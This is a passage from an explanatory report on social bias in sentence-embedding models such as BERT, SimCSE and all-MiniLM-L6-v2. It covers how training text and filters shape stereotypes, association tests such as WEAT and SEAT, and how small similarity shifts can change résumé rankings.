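# Social bias in sentence-embedding models and its effect on decisions about people

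## How sentence embeddings work and how they are used to rank texts about people

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, sentence or document. A neural network called an encoder computes the vector from the text, and its designers train it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A sentence-embedding model is an encoder tuned to produce one vector for a whole sentence or document, so software can search, sort and compare texts by doing arithmetic on their vectors.

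Many of these texts are about people, such as résumés, biographies and application letters. Encoders learn from huge amounts of human writing, including its stereotypes, so they may place the vector for a woman's résumé further from the vector for a job description than that of a man's résumé with the same content. Finding out whether they do requires a basic understanding of where the vectors come from and how software uses them.

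### From words to one vector

Before an encoder can process a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Common words have their own tokens and rarer ones are split into pieces, so a common first name may be a single token while a rare one takes three. The model looks up a fixed vector for each token and adds a vector for the token's position. Each layer of the model (the smaller version of BERT has 12) then updates every token's vector with information from all the others. As a result, the final vector for "bank" in "bank loan" differs from the one in "river bank".

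BERT learns to do this by filling gaps. Devlin and colleagues took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and picked 15% of the tokens at random. They blanked out most of those, swapped a few for random tokens, left a few alone, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This stage, called pre-training, needs no human labels. A network that gets good at these predictions also learns which pronoun usually follows "the nurse said that", which is one way patterns in the training text get into the vectors.

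The output is one vector per token. A 400-token résumé gives 400 vectors of 768 numbers each, and comparing documents calls for a single vector. Pooling is the step that reduces the many to one, most often by averaging:

u = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Here h₁ is the vector of the first token, T is the number of tokens and u is the embedding of the whole text. Some systems instead take the largest value across all tokens at each position in the vector, or keep only the vector of a special marker that opens every input. A name makes up only a few tokens of a résumé, but it can affect the average by more than that share because the layers have already mixed information about it into the vectors of the other words.

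### Why raw BERT vectors compared poorly

The usual score for how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

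Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tested BERT's vectors on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They measured how closely the order of the cosines matched the order of the ratings, with 100 for a perfect match. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81, and the vector of the opening marker scored 29.19. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older and much simpler method that gives each word the same vector in every context, scored 61.32.

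One explanation, from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, is that BERT's training compares the vector of a context with the vectors of words that might fill the gap, but never directly compares two contexts. This makes it hard to derive what the cosine between two context vectors should mean. They also found that BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone, which makes sentences harder to tell apart, and that word frequency distorts the distances between vectors. The vectors of the hundred most common words had an average length of 0.95, against 1.45 for the rarest group measured.

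*PromptBERT* (2022) instead attributes much of the problem to BERT's layers and to token vectors that depend too heavily on word frequency, capitalization and how words are split into pieces. The paper calls these distortions "biases" in the statistical sense, not the social one. The frequency bias could still affect rare surnames, as it does other rare words.

### Sentence-BERT and contrastive fine-tuning

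Reimers and Gurevych fixed the problem by training BERT further on pairs of sentences. Two copies of BERT with identical weights each encode one sentence of a pair. A small classifier then uses the two vectors and the difference between them to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Training on a million labelled pairs took less than 20 minutes and raised the score to 74.89.

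Sentence-BERT is also much faster than the original BERT. To find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences, BERT has to process every pair together, which takes about 50 million runs and 65 hours. Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence once and finishes in about five seconds. It is slightly less accurate in some tests, but its speed explains why anyone with a large number of documents would start with embeddings.

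Most current models use a more direct kind of second-stage training called contrastive fine-tuning. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the standard form. Take a batch of N texts, each with a matching partner. For text i, with vector hᵢ and partner hᵢ⁺, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺) / τ) ]

The denominator sums over all N partners in the batch, including the right one, so the fraction is the right partner's share of the total. The loss falls to zero as that share approaches one. Training adjusts the weights to raise this share, which pulls matching texts together and pushes the rest apart. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in cosine similarity count. With τ at 0.05, a partner at cosine 0.8 weighs about 7.4 times as much as one at 0.7.

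In the simplest version, Gao and colleagues paired each sentence with itself. During training the network randomly switches off some of its internal values, so the two copies get slightly different vectors. Training on these pairs produced a score of 76.25 on the same seven collections. The score rose to 81.57 with human-written sentence pairs, including contradictions as especially hard non-matches. The loss also spreads the vectors out, so they are less crowded into the narrow cone.

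The choice of training pairs determines which texts a model treats as similar. According to its Hugging Face model card, the widely used *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* was trained on 1.17 billion pairs, including duplicate questions from Stack Exchange and data from how-to articles and trivia quizzes. Such pairs are useful for teaching a model to recognize when two texts are about the same subject, but they contain little information about who would do a job well, which is what an employer wants to know.

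### From vectors to decisions

The simplest decision system ranks documents by their similarity to a query. This is search, which OpenAI lists first among the common uses of embeddings. For example, a recruiter's software encodes the job description and every résumé, computes the cosine similarity between the description and each résumé, and shows the recruiter the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers and the job description has the vector (2, 1, 2), whose length is 3. Three people apply for two places on the shortlist. Candidate B has the vector (2, 3, 6), whose length is 7, so the dot product with the job description is 4 + 3 + 12 = 19 and the cosine is 19 / 21, or 0.905.

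| Candidate | Vector | Cosine | Cosine after a small change to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 4, 7) | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| B | (2, 3, 6) | 0.905 | 0.895 |
| C | (12, 3, 4) | 0.897 | 0.897 |

A and B make the shortlist. If B's résumé carried a different name but was otherwise the same, the first number in B's vector might move from 2 to 1.83. B's cosine would then drop by 0.01, and C would take second place. A would stay on the shortlist after the same drop. The effect of a small shift therefore depends on how many other applicants have scores close to the cut-off. If 1,000 applicants had cosines spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80, a drop of 0.01 would move an applicant down about 50 places.

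Many search systems add a second step, in which a slower model re-evaluates the best matches to improve their order. NVIDIA's Nemotron family includes models for both steps, and Oldridge (2026) reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* that the second step improves accuracy. However, the second step can't add a candidate whom the first left out.

The other way to use embeddings is to train a classifier or scoring model on top of them. Reimers and Gurevych tested their vectors this way too, with logistic regression, which turns an embedding u into a probability:

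p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · u + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from past examples with known answers, such as old applications marked "hired" or "rejected". The system then picks everyone who scores above some threshold, or the highest scorers. Cosine ranking uses the encoder's vectors unchanged, whereas a classifier can put more weight on some directions in the vector and ignore others. If one direction tracks gender, a classifier might give it no weight, or it might give it a lot if the past decisions favoured men.

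### The models in use in 2026

Small, old models still account for many downloads. According to Codesota's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page, that model has about 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and turns a text into 384 numbers. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* uses a snapshot from 9 July 2026 of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 ranked first among models of every kind, with 255.4 million downloads in 30 days. Friedman cautions that automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly, so downloads are only a rough sign of use. But the pattern looks stable, since theCUBE Research found that no model published in 2026 had reached the top 25 by downloads over a seven-month period. Bias tests on older encoders are therefore less outdated than their age suggests.

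all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also has a limit that matters for documents about people. It silently drops everything after the first 256 word pieces, according to usage notes on Hugging Face. That is less than a full page of text. Software that feeds in a whole résumé without splitting it would rank people on the opening lines, which is where the name usually is.

Developers build most newer and larger embedding models by taking a language model of the kind that powers chatbots and adapting it with contrastive training. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) treats these as one of two main families, alongside BERT-style encoders. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) covers both, from close relatives of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, E5-Mistral-7B and NV-Embed-v2. Some models of the newer kind are small, such as Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small*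 (2026), which has 677 million parameters and builds on a small Qwen3 language model.

The leading embedding models change quickly. In October, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Dua and Schechter Vera, 2026) introduced a small open model from Google that handles more than text. As of 30 November, the Nemotron family led RTEB, a search benchmark.

Companies that don't want to run an embedding model themselves can pay to use a hosted one. Current options include Cohere's Embed 5 and Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which was released in preview on 10 March (Zhang, 2026, *Which Embedding Model Should You Actually Use in 2026?*). OpenAI still lists text-embedding-3-large as its most capable embedding model and charges 13 cents per million tokens (OpenAI, *text-embedding-3-large*). At that price, encoding a thousand résumés of a thousand tokens each costs 13 cents.

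Outsiders can test a paid service but can't look inside it. Xie (2026) notes in *OpenEmbed* that even when companies release the weights of their leading multimodal models, they withhold some of the data and code from the later stages of training. That makes it hard to trace a difference between groups to its source.

### What counts as bias, and how to measure it

Social bias here means a systematic difference in how a model represents or treats social groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, defines it more narrowly as only those differences that "arise from historical and structural power asymmetries". Under either definition, a claim that a model is biased needs to specify the difference, because it could refer to the geometry of the model's vectors or to who got an interview.

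Researchers commonly separate two kinds of harm, and a ranking can cause both at once. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) credits this distinction to Kate Crawford's work in 2017. Representational harm is harm by misrepresentation. For example, a search for "brilliant scientist" that returns only biographies of men gives a false picture of women, even if nobody loses a job as a result. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) gives loans and jobs as examples. University places and the attention that comes with a high search rank also fit the definition.

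How representational harms lead to allocational ones is less settled than the definitions suggest. The 2023 survey says that representational harms can contribute to allocational ones, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias. If that were always so, finding a stereotype in an encoder would be enough to predict unfair decisions. For a long time, few researchers worked on allocational harms. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a critical survey of research on bias in language technology, listed four papers with techniques aimed at allocational harms and about fifty aimed at stereotyping.

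*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) describes a similar division among measures of bias. An intrinsic measure is computed on the embeddings themselves. The best-known is the association test, which compares how close the vectors for two groups are to the vectors for two sets of words or sentences. Suppose sentences about men have an average cosine similarity of 0.41 with science words and 0.39 with arts words, while sentences about women have 0.38 and 0.42. Subtracting the arts figure from the science figure gives 0.02 for men and −0.04 for women. The difference between these two results, 0.06, is a simple bias score.

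An extrinsic measure is based on what a system does with the embeddings. If a system shortlists 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 equally qualified women, the selection rates are 45% and 30%, regardless of the association test's result. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic measures is less clear when a system ranks by cosine alone, because the cosine between a résumé and a job description is both a property of the embeddings and the score that determines the ranking. An association test on lists of names and science words is much less directly connected to any decision.

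Researchers disagree about how much an encoder's bias affects decisions about people in practice. Some think the encoder carries bias from its training text into the decisions that rely on it. Others think bias scores computed on embeddings provide little information about harm. Still others think the labels a system learns from and the rules it uses to select people matter more than the encoder.

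## The view that encoders absorb stereotypes from web text and pass them on

On this view, encoders learn stereotypes from human writing along with facts, because nothing in their training separates the two. Software that compares people by their vectors would then repeat those stereotypes in its rankings, even if its builders didn't want that.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) provided the best-known evidence for this view in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to the huge collections of web text used to train newer models, and Wilson and Caliskan later applied it to résumé screening.

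The strong version of this view is that encoders trained on language inevitably absorb its stereotypes, so no choice of training text or training method would help. Narayanan announced the first draft of the 2016 paper in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, and warned there that AI trained on language "will inevitably imbibe these biases". The draft's title also included "necessarily", but the published title doesn't. There is much better evidence for the weaker version, that ordinary training on ordinary text usually gives encoders these stereotypes.

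### How shared contexts become distances

Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis from linguistics. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) explains this as the idea that a word's contexts capture much of its meaning. "Coffee" and "tea" often appear near "cup" and "drink", so a model that predicts words from their neighbours predicts better if it gives the two similar vectors. It learns vectors for words about people in the same way.

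Suppose that in a collection of a million sentences, 100,000 contain "he", 50,000 contain "she" and 1,000 contain "engineer". Of the engineer sentences, 160 also contain "he" and 30 contain "she". A network trained to fill the gap in "___ is an engineer" will fit this text best if it gives "he" about five times the probability of "she".

Part of that ratio comes from who the text is about, since "he" is twice as common as "she" overall. The rest comes from how the text describes them. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) isolates this second part by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

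PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

If the words occurred independently, 100 of the engineer sentences would contain "he" and 50 would contain "she". The actual counts are 160 and 30, so the PMI with "engineer" is log(160/100) = 0.47 for "he" and log(30/50) = −0.51 for "she". "She" is underrepresented in the engineer sentences even after accounting for its lower frequency in the whole collection.

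GloVe, the older method that gives each word one fixed vector, turns such counts into distances fairly directly. Caliskan and colleagues explain that the similarity of two GloVe vectors is related to the probability that the words occur close together. They add that compressing the counts into a few hundred numbers per word strengthens the signal, and that earlier pilot work with raw counts found much weaker associations. Compression probably has this effect because it forces words to share patterns. A man's name that never appeared near "engineer" can still end up close to it, because the name occurs in the same contexts as other men's names.

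BERT has no table of counts, but its predictions show the same kind of pattern. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, wrote 5,400 English sentences from templates such as "___ applied for the position of ___", with a word for a man or woman in one slot and a profession in the other. They blanked out the person and recorded the probability that BERT gave to the original word. Then they blanked out the profession as well and recorded the probability again:

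association = log [ P(person word, profession visible) / P(person word, profession hidden) ]

This is the same comparison as PMI, with BERT's predictions in place of counts. The 60 professions were the 20 with the most women in US workforce data, the 20 with the fewest and 20 with an even split. Bartl and colleagues concluded that BERT's associations reflect partly the real workforce and partly stereotypes that the workforce figures don't support.

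### What the training text contains

BERT learned from books and Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that the books were 7,185 self-published novels, and that the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most are seven US presidents, two major figures of Christianity and Queen Victoria. Bender and colleagues cite surveys in which only 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls.

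Later models added much more of the web. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, added news, stories and a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) report in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that about 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a large text-generating model, came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reddit users chose the links in the Reddit collection but mostly didn't write the pages. Critics often point out that these users are mostly young men, and Bender and colleagues report that in the United States 67% are men and 64% are aged 18 to 29. In a public replica of the collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top. Much of the language in the collection is professional journalism, on subjects that Reddit users liked.

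Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned collection of 365 million English documents from a single month of Common Crawl. In a sample of its pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is only a rough guide to where an author lives, since many sites are hosted abroad, but foreign hosting could hardly explain a gap of that size.

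Bender and colleagues' main point about size is that more web text doesn't guarantee a wider range of authors. They argue that people who feel welcome online write more, that crawlers find well-linked sites more easily, and that filters then remove more of the remaining text by marginalized people. The effect of filters is the easiest of these to measure.

### What filters remove

C4's creators deleted every page that contained a word from a list of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex. This filter removed about 30 million documents, or 8% of the total. When Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups, while other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. Of 50 removed documents that mentioned "gay", 36% were neither offensive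 nor sexual.

The filter also removed documents in some dialects at higher rates than others. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model, built from tweets and US census data, to assign each document its most likely variety of English. The filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

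African American English made up just 0.07% of C4 after filtering. Based on the removal rates, its share before filtering was about 0.11%, so nearly all of the scarcity predated the filter. Some of it may be measurement error, because the model used to identify the dialect was built on tweets and could miss it in longer, more formal writing.

To filter web pages for GPT-3's training data, OpenAI used a classifier meant to measure quality. OpenAI trained it to tell Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages, then favoured pages that resembled those sources. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage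 point in a school's average score, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject and style had larger effects on individual articles. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Pieces with first- or second-person pronouns scored about 5 points lower, which disadvantages the style people use in application letters. The filter did not score accurate news sources higher than unreliable ones.

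Filtering training text can change how a model represents a group, as well as how much of the group's own writing the model is trained on. Bender and colleagues give the example of "twink", a slang word for a type of young gay man. Deleting pages that contain it removes sites that gay people built for themselves, so other people write a larger share of the remaining text about them. They also cite work on disability, which found that BERT links phrases about disabled people with more negative words. The same work found that gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction came up too often in the texts about mental illness it examined.

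Filtering web text better would probably not solve the whole problem. Charlesworth and Banaji (2021) measured gender stereotypes in word embeddings from more than 65 million words of conversation, books, films and television, including children's speech. The stereotypes appeared consistently across these sources, for more than 600 personality traits and 300 occupations. This is good evidence that ordinary language carries them, whether or not it comes from the web.

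It is harder to show that a particular skew in the text caused a particular skew in a model. Dodge and colleagues put 294,000 questions to a question-answering system whose underlying model was trained on C4. Each question compared two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. The system's answers were among the most favourable for "Jewish" and among the least favourable for "Arab". In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The match is suggestive, but Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link.

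Some evidence counts against this view. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues removed stereotypes from a text collection, balanced the groups in it and fine-tuned several language models on the result. The models' scores on bias benchmarks did not consistently improve. However, these models had already been pre-trained on unedited text, so the experiment mostly shows that fine-tuning on a little edited text doesn't undo the effects of pre-training on much more unedited text. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) offers a more direct method, which traces a word embedding's bias to its sources in the training text.

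### Stereotypes in the sentence pairs

Stereotypes can also enter an encoder during contrastive fine-tuning, because someone has to decide which texts match. Sentence-BERT and the stronger version of SimCSE both used sentence pairs written for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The best-known collection of these pairs is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Paid workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

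Workers who have to invent details quickly tend to use familiar ones. Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to show that collecting sentences this way tends to amplify stereotypes. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, list some of the words in SNLI most strongly tied to each gender, including "mascara" and "knits" for "woman" and "wrestling", "poker" and "suits" for men.

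Proebsting and Poliak gave the workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and found similar gender stereotypes in the sentences the models wrote. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, Mistral wrote "The women are shopping for clothes" as its false sentence.

The effect of such a pair on an embedding depends on the pair's label. If "a nurse is at work" and "a woman is at work" count as a match, training pulls them together and associates the job with the gender. The hiking and shopping sentences contradict each other, so training pushes them apart. It is unclear whether that would strengthen any stereotype. Rudinger et al. and Proebsting and Poliak studied the text of the pairs but did not train embeddings on them.

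In the widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, pairs of this type are a tiny minority of the training data. *Sentence Transformers*, a copy of its model card, lists 277,230 pairs from SNLI and a similar collection, or 0.02% of the 1.17 billion total. Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018 account for 726 million pairs, or 62%. A small source with a high weight could still have influenced the model far more than its size suggests, because the developers drew from each source with its own weight, according to the model card on Hugging Face. They trained for 100,000 steps of 1,024 pairs, or 102 million pairs in all, so training can have used at most 9% of the list.

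### A counterexample from entailment training

Training on the same type of sentence pair can also reduce stereotyping, depending on the task the model learns. In *Logic Against Bias*, Luo and Glass (2023) trained classifiers to read two sentences together and decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the classifiers with SimCSE embeddings on StereoSet, a test that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation of a sentence. They also tested whether the models linked 65 occupations to men or to women.

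The fairness scores below are for BERT-based models. A score of 100 means the model picked the stereotyped option exactly half the time, or linked the occupations equally to men and women.

| Model | StereoSet, within a sentence | StereoSet, between sentences | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 89.9 | 93.4 | 91.3 |
| SimCSE, each sentence paired with itself | 83.4 | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| SimCSE, human-written pairs | 74.8 | 80.7 | 30.5 |
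| Entailment classifier, exact scores | 87.5 | 97.0 | 68.6 |
| Entailment classifier, labels only | 95.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 |

Both SimCSE models showed more bias than plain BERT, and the one trained on human-written pairs showed the most. Luo and Glass conclude that learning similarity causes the bias and that learning logic reduces it. This counts against the strong version of the view, because the entailment classifiers started from the same pre-trained BERT and still showed less stereotyping than the embeddings.

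There are two reasons for caution. First, plain BERT looks fair partly because it captures less meaning. It recognized the gender of words such as "aunt" only 64% of the time, against 97% for SimCSE with human-written pairs, and a model that often fails to recognize gender can't reliably apply gender stereotypes. Second, much of the classifiers' advantage comes from using only three labels. Two options labeled "neutral" are tied, even if their exact scores differ. An employer with a thousand applicants needs finer distinctions, and with exact scores the BERT classifier was less fair than plain BERT on two of the three tests.

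### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues adapted a psychology test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), to measure stereotypes in word vectors. In the IAT, people sort words into categories by pressing keys as fast as they can. If they are faster when male names share a key with career words than when female names do, psychologists take this as a sign that they associate men with careers. Caliskan and colleagues' version, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), replaces reaction times with the cosine similarity between word vectors.

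The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names. It also uses two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as career words and family words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

The test statistic adds up the scores in X and subtracts those in Y:

S = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

The effect size d divides the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

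d = [ mean of s over X − mean of s over Y ] / standard deviation of s over X and Y

For example, take two names per group with invented scores:

| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Joan | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The men average 0.15 and the women −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The four scores have a mean of zero and their squares add up to 0.10, so the sample standard deviation is √(0.10 / 3) = 0.183. The effect size is 0.30 / 0.183, or about 1.64.

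That is close to the highest value possible with four words, which is 1.73. But it could still be a coincidence. To check, WEAT regroups the names in every possible way and asks how often a random grouping gives a statistic as large as the real one. The real statistic is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. Four names can form two groups of two in only six ways, with these results:

| Names in the first group | Statistic |
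|---|---|
| John, Paul | 0.60 |
| John, Amy | 0.20 |
| John, Joan | 0.00 |
| Paul, Amy | 0.00 |
| Paul, Joan | −0.20 |
| Amy, Joan | −0.60 |

The real grouping ranks first, but it would do so by chance one time in six. Its p-value is therefore 1/6, or 0.17, and no set of four scores could bring it below the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight names per group there are 12,870 groupings, and the smallest possible p-value is below 0.0001.

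The effect size measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are in absolute terms. If all four scores were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.64. The effect size can therefore be large even when the differences in cosine are too small to change many rankings.

### What Caliskan and colleagues found

They applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens from Common Crawl. They did not train the vectors themselves, and chose ones that developers were already using so that the results would apply to real software. WEAT has ten standard tests, as *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) sets out. Four of them compare as follows with earlier results from people:

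| Association | Effect size in people (IAT) | Effect size in GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Men's names with career, women's with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

European American names were also closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. Each association in the table runs in the same direction in both columns, but the effect sizes aren't comparable, because the IAT's subjects are people and WEAT's are words. The table therefore doesn't show that gender bias about careers is stronger in GloVe than in the public. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated the tests with word2vec, another method, on vectors trained on Google News, every effect was again large and statistically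 significant.

They also compared the vectors with US labour and census data. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer each word was to female words than to male words. This measure had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in 2015. For names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census was 0.84.

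This makes the vectors look accurate as well as biased, and Caliskan has called their accuracy "astonishing" in Princeton Alumni Weekly. But for an employer, an accurate association can be as harmful as a false one. Most nurses are women, but that doesn't show which of two applicants is the better nurse. An encoder that learned the statistic perfectly could still rank a man's application for a nursing job too low.

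Caliskan and colleagues go further and write that their results replicate a known case of discrimination in inviting job candidates. That overstates the evidence. In the field experiment they cite, employers decided whom to call back, whereas Caliskan and colleagues measured how close names were to pleasant words, which involved no hiring decisions. Their tests also used single words, each with one fixed vector. Other researchers later adapted WEAT to sentence encoders and questioned whether it was still valid.

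### Three routes from a vector to a decision

An encoder that has absorbed a stereotype can affect a decision most directly by shifting a similarity score. Caliskan and colleagues describe a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word's vector is. The program would give a review a lower rating if an actor had an African American name, even if the rest of the text was the same. Bartl and colleagues likewise argue that a model that doesn't associate female terms with engineering is likely to rank a man above an equally qualified woman for an engineering job.

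The size of the shift depends on the length of the text. Suppose a résumé's embedding is the plain average of 400 token vectors, each of length 1, and that one name has a cosine of 0.30 with the job description and another has 0.10. Replacing the first name with the second lowers the tokens' average cosine with the job description by 0.20 / 400 = 0.0005. With the 1,000 evenly spread applicants from the earlier example, that would move someone down two or three places. For a 20-token profile, the drop would be 0.01, or about 50 places. (The exact change in the embedding's cosine also depends on the length of the averaged vector.) So if a name does change the rank of a full résumé by much, most of the effect must come from the mixing in the encoder's layers, which tests on fixed word vectors can't detect.

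A classifier trained on the embeddings can also use them to tell groups apart. Luo and Glass embedded masculine and feminine terms with a SimCSE model and found that a straight boundary separated them with high accuracy. Logistic regression draws this kind of boundary, so it can learn a preference for men if past decisions favored them. Suppose two applicants differ only by 0.2 along the direction that separates the genders, and the classifier gives that direction a weight of 5. The sum inside the logistic formula then differs by 1, which can lower a 50% chance of selection to 27%.

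This can happen without any stereotype, because an encoder could place men and women at equal distances from every career word and still separate them along some other direction. Caliskan and colleagues point out that removing names is only a partial remedy, since bias can also enter through proxies. A résumé that mentions a women's college or a softball team may fall on the same side of the boundary as one with a woman's name. Other researchers, beginning with Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2016, have tried to remove the gender direction from the vectors.

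Finally, an encoder may represent some people's writing less well. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on filtered text to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, including in search, though they did not test this. Poor representation can lower a score even when the encoder has learned no negative association. Suppose an encoder adds a random error to the vector of a text in an unfamiliar dialect, and the error is 30% as long as the vector. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random error is almost always at nearly a right angle to the job description's vector. The error makes the text's vector longer but no more similar to the job description, so the cosine is divided by √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044. A score of 0.80 falls to about 0.77.

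Rare names could have the same problem, and association tests are badly suited to detecting it. Caliskan and colleagues chose the largest set of GloVe vectors partly so that uncommon names would have usable vectors, but they still had to drop some African American names that were too rare. Their result for names therefore leaves out some of the people whose names an encoder is likely to represent worst.

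## The view that bias scores on embeddings are weak evidence of harm

Critics of bias scores mostly accept that encoders learn stereotypes, but they doubt that a score such as WEAT's effect size measures how strong a stereotype is in a given encoder or predicts whether it will harm anyone. On this view, an employer who picked the encoder with the lowest score would have little reason to expect fairer shortlists.

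Some of the strongest doubts came from researchers who built the tests. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended WEAT from words to sentences in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, but their results led them to question whether the extension worked. Other critics objected that researchers rarely explained which harm their scores were meant to measure.

### The association test for sentences

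May and colleagues' Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word from WEAT into several short template sentences and runs WEAT's calculation on the sentence vectors. A name might appear in "That is Tia." or "Jamel is here." and an attribute word in "There is love." or "They are evil." May and colleagues call these sentences "semantically bleached" because the templates add almost no meaning to the inserted word. If the vectors for sentences with two different names differ in how close they are to those for the pleasant sentences, the difference should therefore come from the names.

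May and colleagues tested seven encoders. The simplest averages GloVe vectors. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder each turn a sentence into one vector. ELMo, GPT and BERT produce a vector for each token, so the researchers averaged ELMo's vectors, took GPT's last one and used BERT's vector for the opening marker. The table gives effect sizes from the sentence version of WEAT for three of its standard associations.

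| Encoder | Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | Men's names career, women's names family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 1.56 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| InferSent | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| GenSen | 1.22 | 0.97 | 1.63 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| ELMo | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
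| BERT | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

By the usual convention an effect above 0.8 is large, so InferSent shows a large racial association and BERT almost none.

SEAT can also test stereotypes that are hard to express in single words, such as the "angry black woman" stereotype. InferSent and GenSen placed black women's names closer than white women's names to the stereotype's adjectives, with effect sizes of 0.98 and 1.05, while BERT's was −0.17. Another example is a double bind that psychologists have found in workplaces. People tend to see women who clearly succeed in a typically male job as less likable than similar men, and women whose success is unclear as less competent. May and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills." After they corrected for the number of tests, the only double-bind associations left were in the bleached sentences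 about competence, where some encoders linked women's names with incompetence even though the sentences didn't mention a job.

### Results that didn't fit together

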